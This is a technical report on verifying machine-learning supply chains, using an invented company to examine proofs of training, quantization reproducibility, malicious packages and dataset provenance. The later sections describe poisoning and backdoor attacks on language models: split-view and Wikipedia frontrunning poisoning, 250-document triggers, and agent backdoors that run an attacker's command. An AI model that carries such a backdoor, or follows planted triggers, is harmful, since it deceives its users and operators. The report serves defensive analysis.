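Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by having the trainer prove how large the finished model's error is on some test texts. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to them. The researchers estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They made these estimates by adding up separate measurements of the main components on artificial inputs, not by timing complete proofs for real models.

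The system is called a proof of training, but it doesn't show which data or code produced the weights. It would reveal a backdoor only if the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test texts. In 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that no proof of training had scaled to large models with reasonable overhead. This system's proof is fast, but it doesn't change that conclusion because it covers only the finished model.

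### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read or alter. The hardware computes a digest of the program running there and uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement containing the digest. A checker compares the digest with that of a program they have approved. For training, the GPU needs the same protection because it does most of the computing. NVIDIA sells GPUs with this feature, which it calls confidential computing. Intel's Atlas framework combines protected hardware with signed records of the stages of a model's production and a transparency log.

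At Quillmere, a protected training program could compute the digest of each letter just before using it. The same program would then handle both training and logging, so the operating system could no longer give the logging program a different letter from the one used in training. Attestation would not require anyone to repeat the run or obtain identical weights, which makes it attractive for long pretraining jobs.

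Liu and Tsai list what a checker has to assume: the chip isolates the program, nobody can forge the chip's signature, the digest covers the program and configuration that ran, and somebody competent has approved that program. The approval is needed because attestation does not show that the program is harmless. Quillmere's customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of Quillmere's administrators. For a short fine-tuning job, a second run on different hardware is a better check, since it doesn't depend on the security of one manufacturer's chips.

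### Why conversion needs its own record

Checks on the training run do not protect customers from a bad conversion of the model to another file format. Some older formats, such as pickle, can run malicious code when somebody opens the file, so people use services that convert models to safer formats. In 2024 the security firm HiddenLayer described how an attacker could hijack a Hugging Face service of this kind. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the case as a threat even to models from honest publishers.

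If Quillmere sent `c5d0` to a hijacked conversion service, the service could insert a backdoor into the converted file. The fine-tuning record would still be correct because it covers only `c5d0`. The release team might then sign the converted file without knowing about the backdoor.

An attacker who controls the service may be able to falsify the conversion record too. But if that record lists `c5d0` as the input and gives all the settings, someone else can repeat the conversion and expose the altered output. This is far more practical than repeating the training because a conversion takes much less computing.

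### The study of quantized models

Liu and Tsai's October 2026 study measured how often outsiders could repeat a quantization. People who run a language model on their own computer typically download a quantized version, usually from someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who quantized the model can sign the smaller file, but a dishonest one can sign a backdoored file just as easily.

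The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, the format of a popular program called llama.cpp. Two had no usable weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file in each, the researchers looked for four pieces of information:

- the original weights;
- the version of the quantization program;
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which contains statistics on how important each weight is;
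- the environment in which somebody built the quantization program, such as the compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) and the type of processor.

None of the 198 repositories recorded everything, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named the version of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler or the type of processor.

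The original weights and any calibration file were obtainable for 148 repositories, or for 111 if the repository had to contain the weights. The result of 0 out of 198 therefore means that the records are incomplete, not that nobody could reproduce the files. A checker can also guess the environment and see whether the output matches, which worked for at least three files.

#### The trial with eight files

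The researchers then tried to re-derive eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models with between 0.8 and 7 billion parameters. All four came from one publisher, who discloses more than most do.

| Information used | Processor type | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| The model card and the files it refers to | x86 or arm64 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the missing recipe and compiler setting | x86 | 7 of 8 |
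| The same, plus the missing recipe and compiler setting | arm64 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe determines how precisely the program stores each part of the model. For three of the four models, the publisher had kept some parts at a higher precision than the standard preset does. The model card listed only the general format, but the researchers could read the details from the published file. They also used the recipe to reproduce both files of a fifth model, from IBM's Granite family, on x86.

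The one failure on x86 was the 4-bit version of the largest model. The publisher had made it with an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the instructions the processor supports. The researchers tried six configurations, and none matched. On arm64, two 8-bit files also failed because the program stored some blocks of zeros differently, which changed the files' digests but not the numbers they represent.

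#### The compiler setting

Many processors can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in a single operation and round once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if the processor rounds the product first, and to 0.0001 if it doesn't. Whether a program uses the combined operation depends on the compiler and the processor.

During quantization, llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the best scale for each one. The scale is the factor that converts the stored whole numbers back into weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them and change the numbers stored for the block. Removing timestamps and similar details, which is often enough to make ordinary software builds reproducible, does not remove this difference because it is in the weights themselves.

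Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an arm64 Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. With the default settings, the two computers produced different files for three of the four formats tested. When they built the program with `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from combining a multiplication and an addition into one operation, the files matched for all four formats.

The option barely affected the model's quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured this for only one model and one format. A llama.cpp contributor had already proposed making the option the default, but in September 2026 the project had not yet adopted it.

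#### The calibration file

The researchers also tried to recompute one model's calibration file from the text that its publisher had used. None of the 186 sets of values in the recomputed file matched the original exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.0055%. When the researchers quantized the model with the recomputed file, 141 of its 335 tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) came out different. A publisher should therefore keep the original calibration file available and record its digest.

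For `f26b`, Quillmere's conversion record should include this digest, the version of the quantization program, the compiler setting, the processor type and the precision of each part of the model. SLSA's format already has fields that could hold all this, as Liu and Tsai note, but no rule requires publishers to fill them in this way. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so that customers don't each have to repeat it themselves.

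#### Why a close match is not enough

A checker who does not know the build environment has to tolerate small differences in the weights. In one comparison, honest rounding differences changed 0.22% of a 4-bit model's weights. The same study used a size threshold to distinguish such differences from tampering. When the threshold allowed for the honest differences between several environments, an attacker could hide about 2 million small changes in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

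A more selective attack needed far fewer changes. The researchers slightly altered the stored numbers for a single word, so that the model continued "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the change, though an exact comparison would have.

Spot checks would not solve this problem either. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks that a checker could test separately. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the checker would need to test about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. The checker would probably also have to download all 14 gigabytes of the original weights to confirm that the inputs were right, and so might as well repeat the whole conversion.

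#### Attacks that re-derivation cannot find

An exact match shows that the conversion was faithful to its inputs. Several problems remain outside its reach:

- **Malicious original weights.** A publisher can prepare weights that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this for GGUF in 2025. An honest conversion reproduces the backdoor exactly, so the digests match.
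- **A harmful calibration file.** The record shows which file the publisher used, but not whether they chose it to influence the result.
- **Methods that run on GPUs.** Some quantization programs use GPUs and may not give identical results on different machines. Liu and Tsai suggest hardware attestation for these cases, though they did not test it.

Hardware attestation does not help against malicious original weights either, since the approved program would run as intended. The researchers tried Egashira and colleagues' published code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and did not get a working attack, but one preliminary attempt on a small model offers little reassurance. Quillmere should therefore run its safety tests on `f26b`, the file its customers will use, as well as on `c5d0`.

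## Vulnerable and malicious frameworks and packages

A training job can run exactly as recorded and still produce a bad model if one of its packages was flawed or malicious. Google claimed in its October 2023 proposal that provenance records save money when somebody finds a vulnerability in a machine-learning framework, because users "can quickly identify which models need to be retrained". However, many vulnerabilities give no reason to retrain anything. The right response to an advisory, the public notice of a flaw, depends on what the flaw could have affected.

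| What the flaw could affect | What the training record shows | Is retraining needed? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training machine | Which jobs used the package | No, unless an intruder went on to change a model | Stolen passwords and keys; other systems the machine could reach |
| The weights | Which models those jobs produced | Possibly, after analysis | Whether the job ran the faulty code; models derived from the affected ones |
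| Code that runs when somebody loads or uses the model | Which files the release contains, but not the user's own software | No | File formats, serving software and copies that others have downloaded |

The advisory may not be enough to determine which row applies. A malicious package can do anything the training job has permission to do, so the team has to find out what the package did.

### Attacks on the training machine

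PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training models, publishes experimental builds every night. In 2022 the Linux builds needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. That December somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The standard installer preferred the PyPI copy, so anyone who used it to install a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package (PyTorch, 2022). Its code ran only when a script imported `triton`, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. According to Wiz (2022), the code collected files and system information and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data.

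If Quillmere had built a training container that week, the container's bill of materials would list `torchtriton`, and Quillmere could use the provenance records to find every job that used the container. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the program changed any models, so Quillmere would not need to retrain, but it would need to replace every password and key the jobs could read. A sandbox would have stopped the theft only if it also blocked DNS queries, which administrators often allow.

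Two malicious packages from May 2026, mistralai 2.4.6 and guardrails-ai 0.10.1, also stole credentials. They were part of the campaign that gave the TanStack packages valid provenance. Developers use mistralai to call Mistral's models and guardrails-ai to check the text that enters and leaves a language model. The security firm Socket, quoted by The Hacker News, found that importing guardrails-ai on a Linux machine was enough to download and run a second program. Microsoft found that mistralai also downloaded a credential stealer, which had a one-in-six chance of deleting all files on machines that seemed to be in Israel or Iran. Mistral said its investigation pointed to an affected developer's device.

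The digest of such a package identifies only the code inside it. The attacker can replace the second program on the server at any time, so the record cannot show what ran on a given day. If Quillmere found guardrails-ai 0.10.1 in a training container, it would need network logs or a copy of the downloaded program to rule out changes to the weights. Quillmere would be more likely to find the package in an application that uses a model, and no training record covers that application.

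The JavaScript version of the malware kept checking an access token it had created, and deleted the user's files if somebody revoked the token. Investigators therefore had to isolate the machine and copy its disk before revoking anything.

Attackers often aim to steal credentials. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a similar theft early in 2026 through a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. None of these accounts mentions altered weights, although an investigator looking for stolen credentials might not notice them.

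### Packages that could have altered the weights

Some flaws change a model without anyone intending it. Chaudhuri and colleagues give as examples a framework that performs a mathematical operation wrongly and one that compiles a model incorrectly for specialised processors. Programs that save checkpoints or quantize models can also change the weights. How much work the team has to repeat depends on where the flaw is. If it is in the quantization program, Quillmere only has to convert `c5d0` again. If a long job switched to a faulty framework version halfway through, the team can resume from the last checkpoint before the switch.

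A malicious package can change a model, and *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) shows how little code this takes. All the packages in a Python program share the same memory. In one example, a package's start-up file imports PyTorch and sets PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0. Any later calculation that takes pi from PyTorch then uses 3.0, whichever package the program imports first. In another, a function in the package finds the function that called it and changes local variables that the caller never passed to it. An attacker can hide either trick in compiled code.

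Gao and colleagues were mainly concerned with services that run models, where such a package could weaken the model's resistance to attack or switch off its defences. The package makes no suspicious system calls and causes no unusual network traffic, so monitoring designed to catch a credential thief would miss it. A malicious package could use the same access during training. For example, a package that draws progress bars could raise the learning rate in memory, and Quillmere's record would still list 0.00002, the value the engineer passed at launch. The record would contain no trace of the package except the container's digest.

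*One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) considers an attacker who compromises a library to manipulate a machine-learning system's random numbers, which could covertly harm a model's accuracy, privacy or fairness. The provenance record would correctly list seed 17, but the compromised library could generate a different sequence from that seed than the original library would.

Repeating the run would expose these attacks only if the second run used a clean version of the package. Uncompromised runs can also end with different weights, so Quillmere would then need to compare how the two models behave.

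An attacker may also target the framework's build process. In 2024 Stawinski described a way to inject code through the GitHub machines that build and test PyTorch. Meiklejohn and colleagues list this among the attacks demonstrated on frameworks. A malicious release made this way could have reached users from PyTorch's own index with the expected digest, whereas the fake `torchtriton` had a different digest from the genuine package.

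### Vulnerable code shipped with a model

Loading a model can run code, either because the file is in an unsafe format such as pickle or because the developer allows the framework to download scripts from the hub. The publisher has to save the same weights in a safer format or repair the script, because retraining does not fix either problem. The fixed model then needs a new release with its own record.

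*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how far such models spread. The study searched for references to 16,977 Hugging Face models that an automated scanner had flagged, mostly for code that could run when the model was loaded or used.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Packages from repositories that refer to the models | 68 | 185 packages |
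| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 models |
| Web applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One of the flagged models is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned versions have moved to SafeTensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code. The scanner flagged only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models in the study, but a model without a flag may not have been scanned.

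The figures measure possible exposure, since a program may reference a model without loading it. The most frequently referenced model is a test model that projects mainly use in automated checks. The researchers also examined how developers load 289 of the models, and judged 553 of 554 relevant loading paths to be vulnerable. That count includes code that does not specify PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, a safeguard that recent versions turn on by default, so some of these paths may be safe.

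Nguyen and colleagues found no check of a model's origin or digest in any of the recurring code patterns they extracted. Their method keeps only the most frequent patterns, so the result shows that such checks are rare but does not rule them out. Existing safeguards do not replace these checks. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found several vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's scanning and in the safe mode of Keras, another framework.

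The vulnerable code may also be in software that the user installs separately. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) presents an attack on the random number generator that an image-generating model relies on. The weights remain identical to the official release, so their signature and provenance record are still valid. Quillmere's customers would have to search the bill of materials for their own serving software. Even then they could miss a malicious prompt template or settings file. Arif and colleagues observe that signed packages, dependency locks and container attestations rarely cover such files.

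### Searching 120 models for one package

Suppose Quillmere has 120 models and trained 70 of them after the release of version 2.3.1 of `gradfuse`, an invented library that speeds up training. An advisory now reports that this version computes some weight updates incorrectly when a training job uses its memory-saving mode.

The company first has to turn the version number into digests. PyPI offers version 2.3.1 as four files with different digests, one for each of three operating systems and one with the source code. Quillmere also compiled a copy for its own processors, and no advisory will contain that copy's digest, so the search should use the name and version as well as the digests. The name alone would not be enough in a case like `torchtriton`, where the genuine and malicious packages had the same name.

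The bills of materials show that six of Quillmere's 40 containers include the faulty version. From there the search continues as follows:

| Step | Source of the information | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with every model | Model inventory | 120 |
| Keep those whose record identifies a container | Provenance records | 96 |
| Keep those trained in one of the six containers | Provenance records | 18 |
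| Add models derived from these 18 | Provenance records | 25 |
| Keep those affected by the memory-saving mode, directly or through a base model | Saved configurations | 16 |
| Find those in use | Deployment list | 6, in 9 services |

Of the 16 affected models, 11 come from jobs that used the faulty mode and five are derived from those 11. Three of the five are 4-bit versions, which Quillmere only has to convert again after it has retrained the originals. That leaves at most 13 models to retrain. The company should retrain one first and test whether the corrected version makes a noticeable difference. It should then prioritize the six models in use, but a derived model has to wait until its base model is ready, even if no service uses the base model.

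#### The models the search missed

The search could not cover the 24 models whose records are missing or do not identify a container, so their absence from the results does not show that they are unaffected. Ten of them date from before the release of version 2.3.1, so Quillmere can rule them out. Old job logs cover another nine and show that four used the faulty mode. No evidence survives for the last five. The search therefore missed between 20% (four of 20) and 36% (nine of 25) of the affected models.

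Undeclared downloads cause an error that is harder to notice. If a job installed `gradfuse` after it started, its record identifies a container without the package, so the search wrongly rules the model out.

#### Does the 2023 claim hold?

Without any records, Quillmere would have had to suspect all 70 models trained since the release. The records and some work on old logs reduce that number to at most 25. Google's claim about cost is true in this example, even though a fifth of the records are incomplete.

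Provenance records identify only the models that may have used the package, so the claim that users can identify the models that "need to be retrained" is too strong. Quillmere got the rest of the information it needed from bills of materials, saved configurations and the deployment list. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote more carefully in 2024 of finding the models to be "analyzed and retrained" after an attack on a training platform. They also note that it is often impossible to be certain whether a program executes vulnerable code. Quillmere could be certain because a single setting determined whether the vulnerable code ran. If `gradfuse` had contained malicious code that ran on import, the setting would have been irrelevant, and all 25 models with records would have remained under suspicion.

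### Tools that join the records

Quillmere can answer faster if somebody has already connected these documents. GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition), an open-source project under OpenSSF, loads them into one database. It stores packages, files and known vulnerabilities as points in a network and the relationships between them as links. Someone who starts from an advisory can follow the links from package to container to model instead of opening hundreds of files.

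*From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes using tools such as GUAC to combine model signatures, model cards, SLSA records and AI bills of materials. A company could then find, for example, which models were trained on a poisoned dataset. Maruseac presents this as a vision that builds on the signing project, so it is not yet evidence that such searches work on a large collection of models.

Such a tool still depends on matching digests, and it cannot recover records that nobody wrote. Google Cloud recommends capturing the information while an artifact is being created, then organising it for queries. Even if Quillmere loaded all its documents into GUAC, it would still have no container recorded for those 24 models.

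Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, the general attestation framework that SLSA's format builds on, cannot represent a model's ancestry, because a model may have several parents from different organisations. This seems too strong, since a provenance record can list several models as inputs and each of those models can have its own record. In practice, when a model's ancestry cannot be traced, it is usually because one of those organisations has not published a record.

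### What pinning by digest prevents

A team can pin its packages by listing the digest of each one, so that the installer rejects anything else. Pinning would have blocked the fake `torchtriton`, whose digest differed from that of PyTorch's own package. It also keeps out new releases until somebody updates the list, so a job pinned to an earlier version of mistralai would not have installed 2.4.6.

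Pinning has several limits:

- **It does not assess the package.** If the pinned version is flawed or malicious, every job installs the same bad version.
- **It keeps out repairs.** A job pinned to `gradfuse` 2.3.1 will use the faulty version until somebody changes the list.
- **It covers only what the installer fetches.** The pinned digest of guardrails-ai 0.10.1 would have matched, and the package would still have downloaded its second program.
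- **It has to include indirect dependencies.** A list that contains only the packages the team chose leaves the installer free to select the packages that those need.

Waiting before adopting new packages removes some of the risk. PyTorch's team learned of the fake `torchtriton` on 30 December, so a team that refused packages less than a week old would have avoided it. The rule would also delay urgent fixes, so those need an exception.

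### Why a level does not cover the dependencies

Pinning controls which packages a job receives but doesn't show how their publishers made them. The Build Level of Quillmere's model doesn't show this either, because it doesn't cover the packages in the container, just as it doesn't cover Heron-7B.

A recipient can instead apply SLSA to each dependency separately. SLSA's example is event-stream, in which an attacker who controlled a harmless dependency published a malicious version without updating its source code to match. A provenance record for the dependency would have shown either that it came from the wrong builder or that it didn't match the source. This would not help with `gradfuse`, because a package can come from a secure platform and still contain a mathematical error.

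This approach takes a lot of work because there are so many packages, and a recipient would need a record for each one and an expectation to compare it with. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Hugging Face's `transformers` package, compared with 14 for `requests`, a widely used package for fetching web pages. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could make up a complete AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 packages in total.

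Developers don't seem to pay more attention to this risk in machine learning than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues used a language model to help analyse security discussions in 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub, and found that the pattern was very similar in 50 projects outside machine learning. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow lagged behind the applications built on them. Public discussions are an imperfect measure, since a project may handle security in private.

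SLSA rates each artifact separately so that teams can start with the riskiest ones. In Python, any imported package can alter the others, so a package's purpose is a poor guide to the damage it could do. Quillmere therefore shouldn't put the training framework first and the progress-bar package last based on purpose alone. It should also consider how easily somebody could publish a malicious version of each package, and begin with those that have a single maintainer and no provenance records. It can remove packages that the job doesn't need, which takes less work than checking them.

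## Poisoned datasets and base models

In the `gradfuse` example, an advisory gave Quillmere a package name and version to search for. A poisoned dataset may never get an advisory, because the harmful text in it can go unnoticed. Quillmere's record identifies its letters by the digest `d04f`. Anyone with the data can check it against the digest, but a match doesn't show that the data was clean when the platform computed the digest. A digest's usefulness therefore depends on when it was computed and what it covers.

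### Content that changes after indexing

Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, the curators of many large image datasets publish only a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original websites. Some of the domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content.

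For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

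To test whether a small number of images could do harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. A similar attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen image, worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs of real attacks in two datasets and found none.

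A digest stops this attack if the curator computes it when indexing the image and the user checks it after downloading. Six of the datasets now come with such digests. The digest has to cover the image. One release of LAION-5B had digests of only the address and caption, which stay the same when somebody replaces the image. Two older datasets had image digests, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them.

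Strict checking also throws away a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original digests, so a user who checked every digest would have lost 62% of the surviving images. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the digest just as an attack would. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes the check.

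Suppose Quillmere declares the 2,000 extra example summaries that its script used to download secretly, and fetches them from a published list of addresses. The platform computes a digest of whatever arrives. If an attacker has bought one of the domains and serves a poisoned copy, the record will contain the correct digest of that copy. Quillmere should compare each file with the curator's digest before training and include the curator's list among the dependencies.

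### Content planted before the snapshot

Other datasets are copies of a website at a particular time. English Wikipedia publishes a snapshot twice a month, and many language models train on these snapshots. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. In an attack they call frontrunning, someone could make a malicious edit shortly before the copy, leaving volunteers too little time to undo it.

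The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia this way. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that blocked accounts and edit limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Even a small fraction of 6.5% would still be a large number of documents.

A digest of the snapshot does not help here because the snapshot already contained the malicious text. The table compares a digest from the curator with one from the training platform.

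| When the attacker changes the source | Curator's digest | Platform's digest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the curator copies or indexes it | Matches the poisoned content | Matches the poisoned content |
| After that, but before the download | Does not match, so the user can reject the file | Matches the poisoned content |
| After the platform has made its own copy | Matches the clean copy | Matches the clean copy |

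The remedy for frontrunning is to give moderators more time. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them as long as the attacker doesn't keep repeating the edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The curator could state which procedure they followed in the dataset's own provenance record, and a recipient could refuse snapshots made without a delay.

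### The 250-document study

These attacks would be less worrying if they required a large share of the data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the units into which a tokenizer splits text), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that an attack's success hardly depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing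 power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 250 poisoned documents, it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

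Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so Quillmere can't assume that adding more clean letters would neutralise a few bad ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect. This happened only when the clean data was of the same kind as the poison, and not with general instruction data. Quillmere's letters are all of one kind, so the finding could apply to them.

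The 250-document result has several limits. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, without having to get them past a developer's filters. In a separate test, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

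### What later experiments found

Two studies from 2026 address some of these limits. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comments would reach a training dataset. They worked with copies of pages from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, so they posted nothing on real websites. Three figures determine the estimate:

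- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section;
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when a program extracted the text from the page;
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters that remove unsuitable or low-quality text.

Multiplying these together gives 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate favors the attacker because it assumes that they can post wherever there are comments. Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters offered no special protection against poison.

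Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The bias was clear after pretraining. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million kept less than 15%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. It survived every later stage of training and was stronger in larger models. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and for 10.5% when the trigger was rare. The poisoned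 models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a performance check would not have revealed the backdoor.

The two studies planted different behaviour in small models, and neither establishes what would happen in the largest ones. But they show that the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every attack. In the agent study, a poisoning rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, though that result comes from a single training run.

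### A record that covers billions of documents

Suppose Heron Lab pretrained Heron-7B on one billion web documents, 250 of them poisoned. One digest can identify the whole dataset, but nobody can read that much text. An inspector reading documents at random would have to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned. At 500 documents a day, this would take about 66 years. The inspector would also have to recognise a poisoned document, which is difficult when it looks like ordinary writing, as the most effective poison in the agent study did.

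A dataset digest therefore cannot show that the data is safe, and it's unreasonable to expect a publisher to promise this about a billion documents. The record is more useful once someone has reason to suspect a particular source. If Heron Lab keeps a list with the address, download time and digest of every document, and someone reports that a domain changed owners in March, the lab can find everything it downloaded from that domain afterwards. At 32 bytes each, the digests for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes, but the provenance record needs to contain only the digest of the list.

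Some developers improve their data by having a model rewrite it, so the list should also cover rewritten text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A rewritten document has a new digest, so a search for the original's digest would miss it unless a record links the two.

### Proving that an item was or wasn't in the dataset

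Quillmere's `d04f` is the digest of a list. To prove that one letter was in the dataset, Quillmere would have to hand over the whole list. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a commitment to the dataset that lets the trainer answer questions about single items later. It uses a Merkle tree, which a trainer builds as follows:

1. Sort the items and compute the digest of each one.
2. Join the digests in pairs and compute a digest of each pair.
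3. Repeat the second step with the new digests until only one, the root, remains.
4. Publish the root.

For example, the tree for a dataset of four letters, A, B, C and D, has a digest for each letter, one for the pair AB, one for the pair CD, and the root. To prove that C is in the dataset, Quillmere supplies the digests of D and AB. The checker computes the digest of C, combines it with D's to get the digest of CD, and combines that with AB's. If the result equals the published root, C is in the dataset.

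The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of items adds only one level. A dataset with 1,048,576 items has 20 levels, so a proof consists of 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. For Quillmere's 1,200 letters, 11 digests are enough. These figures are for a plain tree with two branches at each point. The design in the paper adds some information about positions, which makes the proofs slightly larger.

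Proving that an item is absent relies on the sorting. Suppose the items are 12, 31, 58 and 74, and somebody asks about 40. Quillmere proves that 31 and 58 are both in the tree and next to each other. Since 40 would have to be between them, it isn't there. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a tree in which an item's first characters determine its position, so the trainer shows where the path towards the missing item ends.

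In the researchers' test, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. They expect the method to work for billions of entries if the tree is on disk instead of in memory.

Both kinds of proof cover only the exact item checked. If an attacker planted 250 variants of a text and an investigator has found one, a proof that this one is absent doesn't rule out the other 249.

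A more basic problem is that the trainer chooses what to commit to. Suppose Quillmere commits to its 1,200 clean letters and then trains on those letters and 50 poisoned ones. It can truthfully prove that the poisoned letters are not in the committed set, but the model has still learned from them. It could also commit to letters it never used, and the proofs of inclusion would still be valid. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are meaningful only if the commitment is correct, which has to be established through a proof of training, protected hardware or a trusted inspector. The provenance record can offer weaker assurance. If the control plane computes the root from the same private copy it gives to the job, and the job has no other source of data, a recipient has to trust the platform but not the team that started the run.

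### What a base model passes on

A base model passes on the effects of training data that the fine-tuning team never sees. Even if Heron-7B contains a backdoor, its digest, `3e88`, still matches the recorded one.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor. The agents that Hu and colleagues studied kept their backdoors through three further stages of clean training. The English-to-German backdoor did weaken, but the researchers observed this over at least 1,700 steps of continued pretraining, and Quillmere's job has only 57. The steps are not directly comparable, but the difference gives little reason to be confident that Quillmere's job would remove the backdoor.

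Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents one such backdoor for pretrained vision encoders, the parts of a model that process images. A team that tested only the original model could miss such a backdoor, so Quillmere should test Heron-7B before fine-tuning and the summariser afterwards.

The chain of records usually ends before it reaches the pretraining data. If Heron Lab publishes no pretraining record, Quillmere's customers can trace their model only from `f26b` to `c5d0` to `3e88`. A model card may describe the training data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that model cards are often vague about it and that nothing prevents a publisher from lying. Quillmere can ask Heron Lab for a record, choose a base model that has one, or accept the gap and tell its customers about it.

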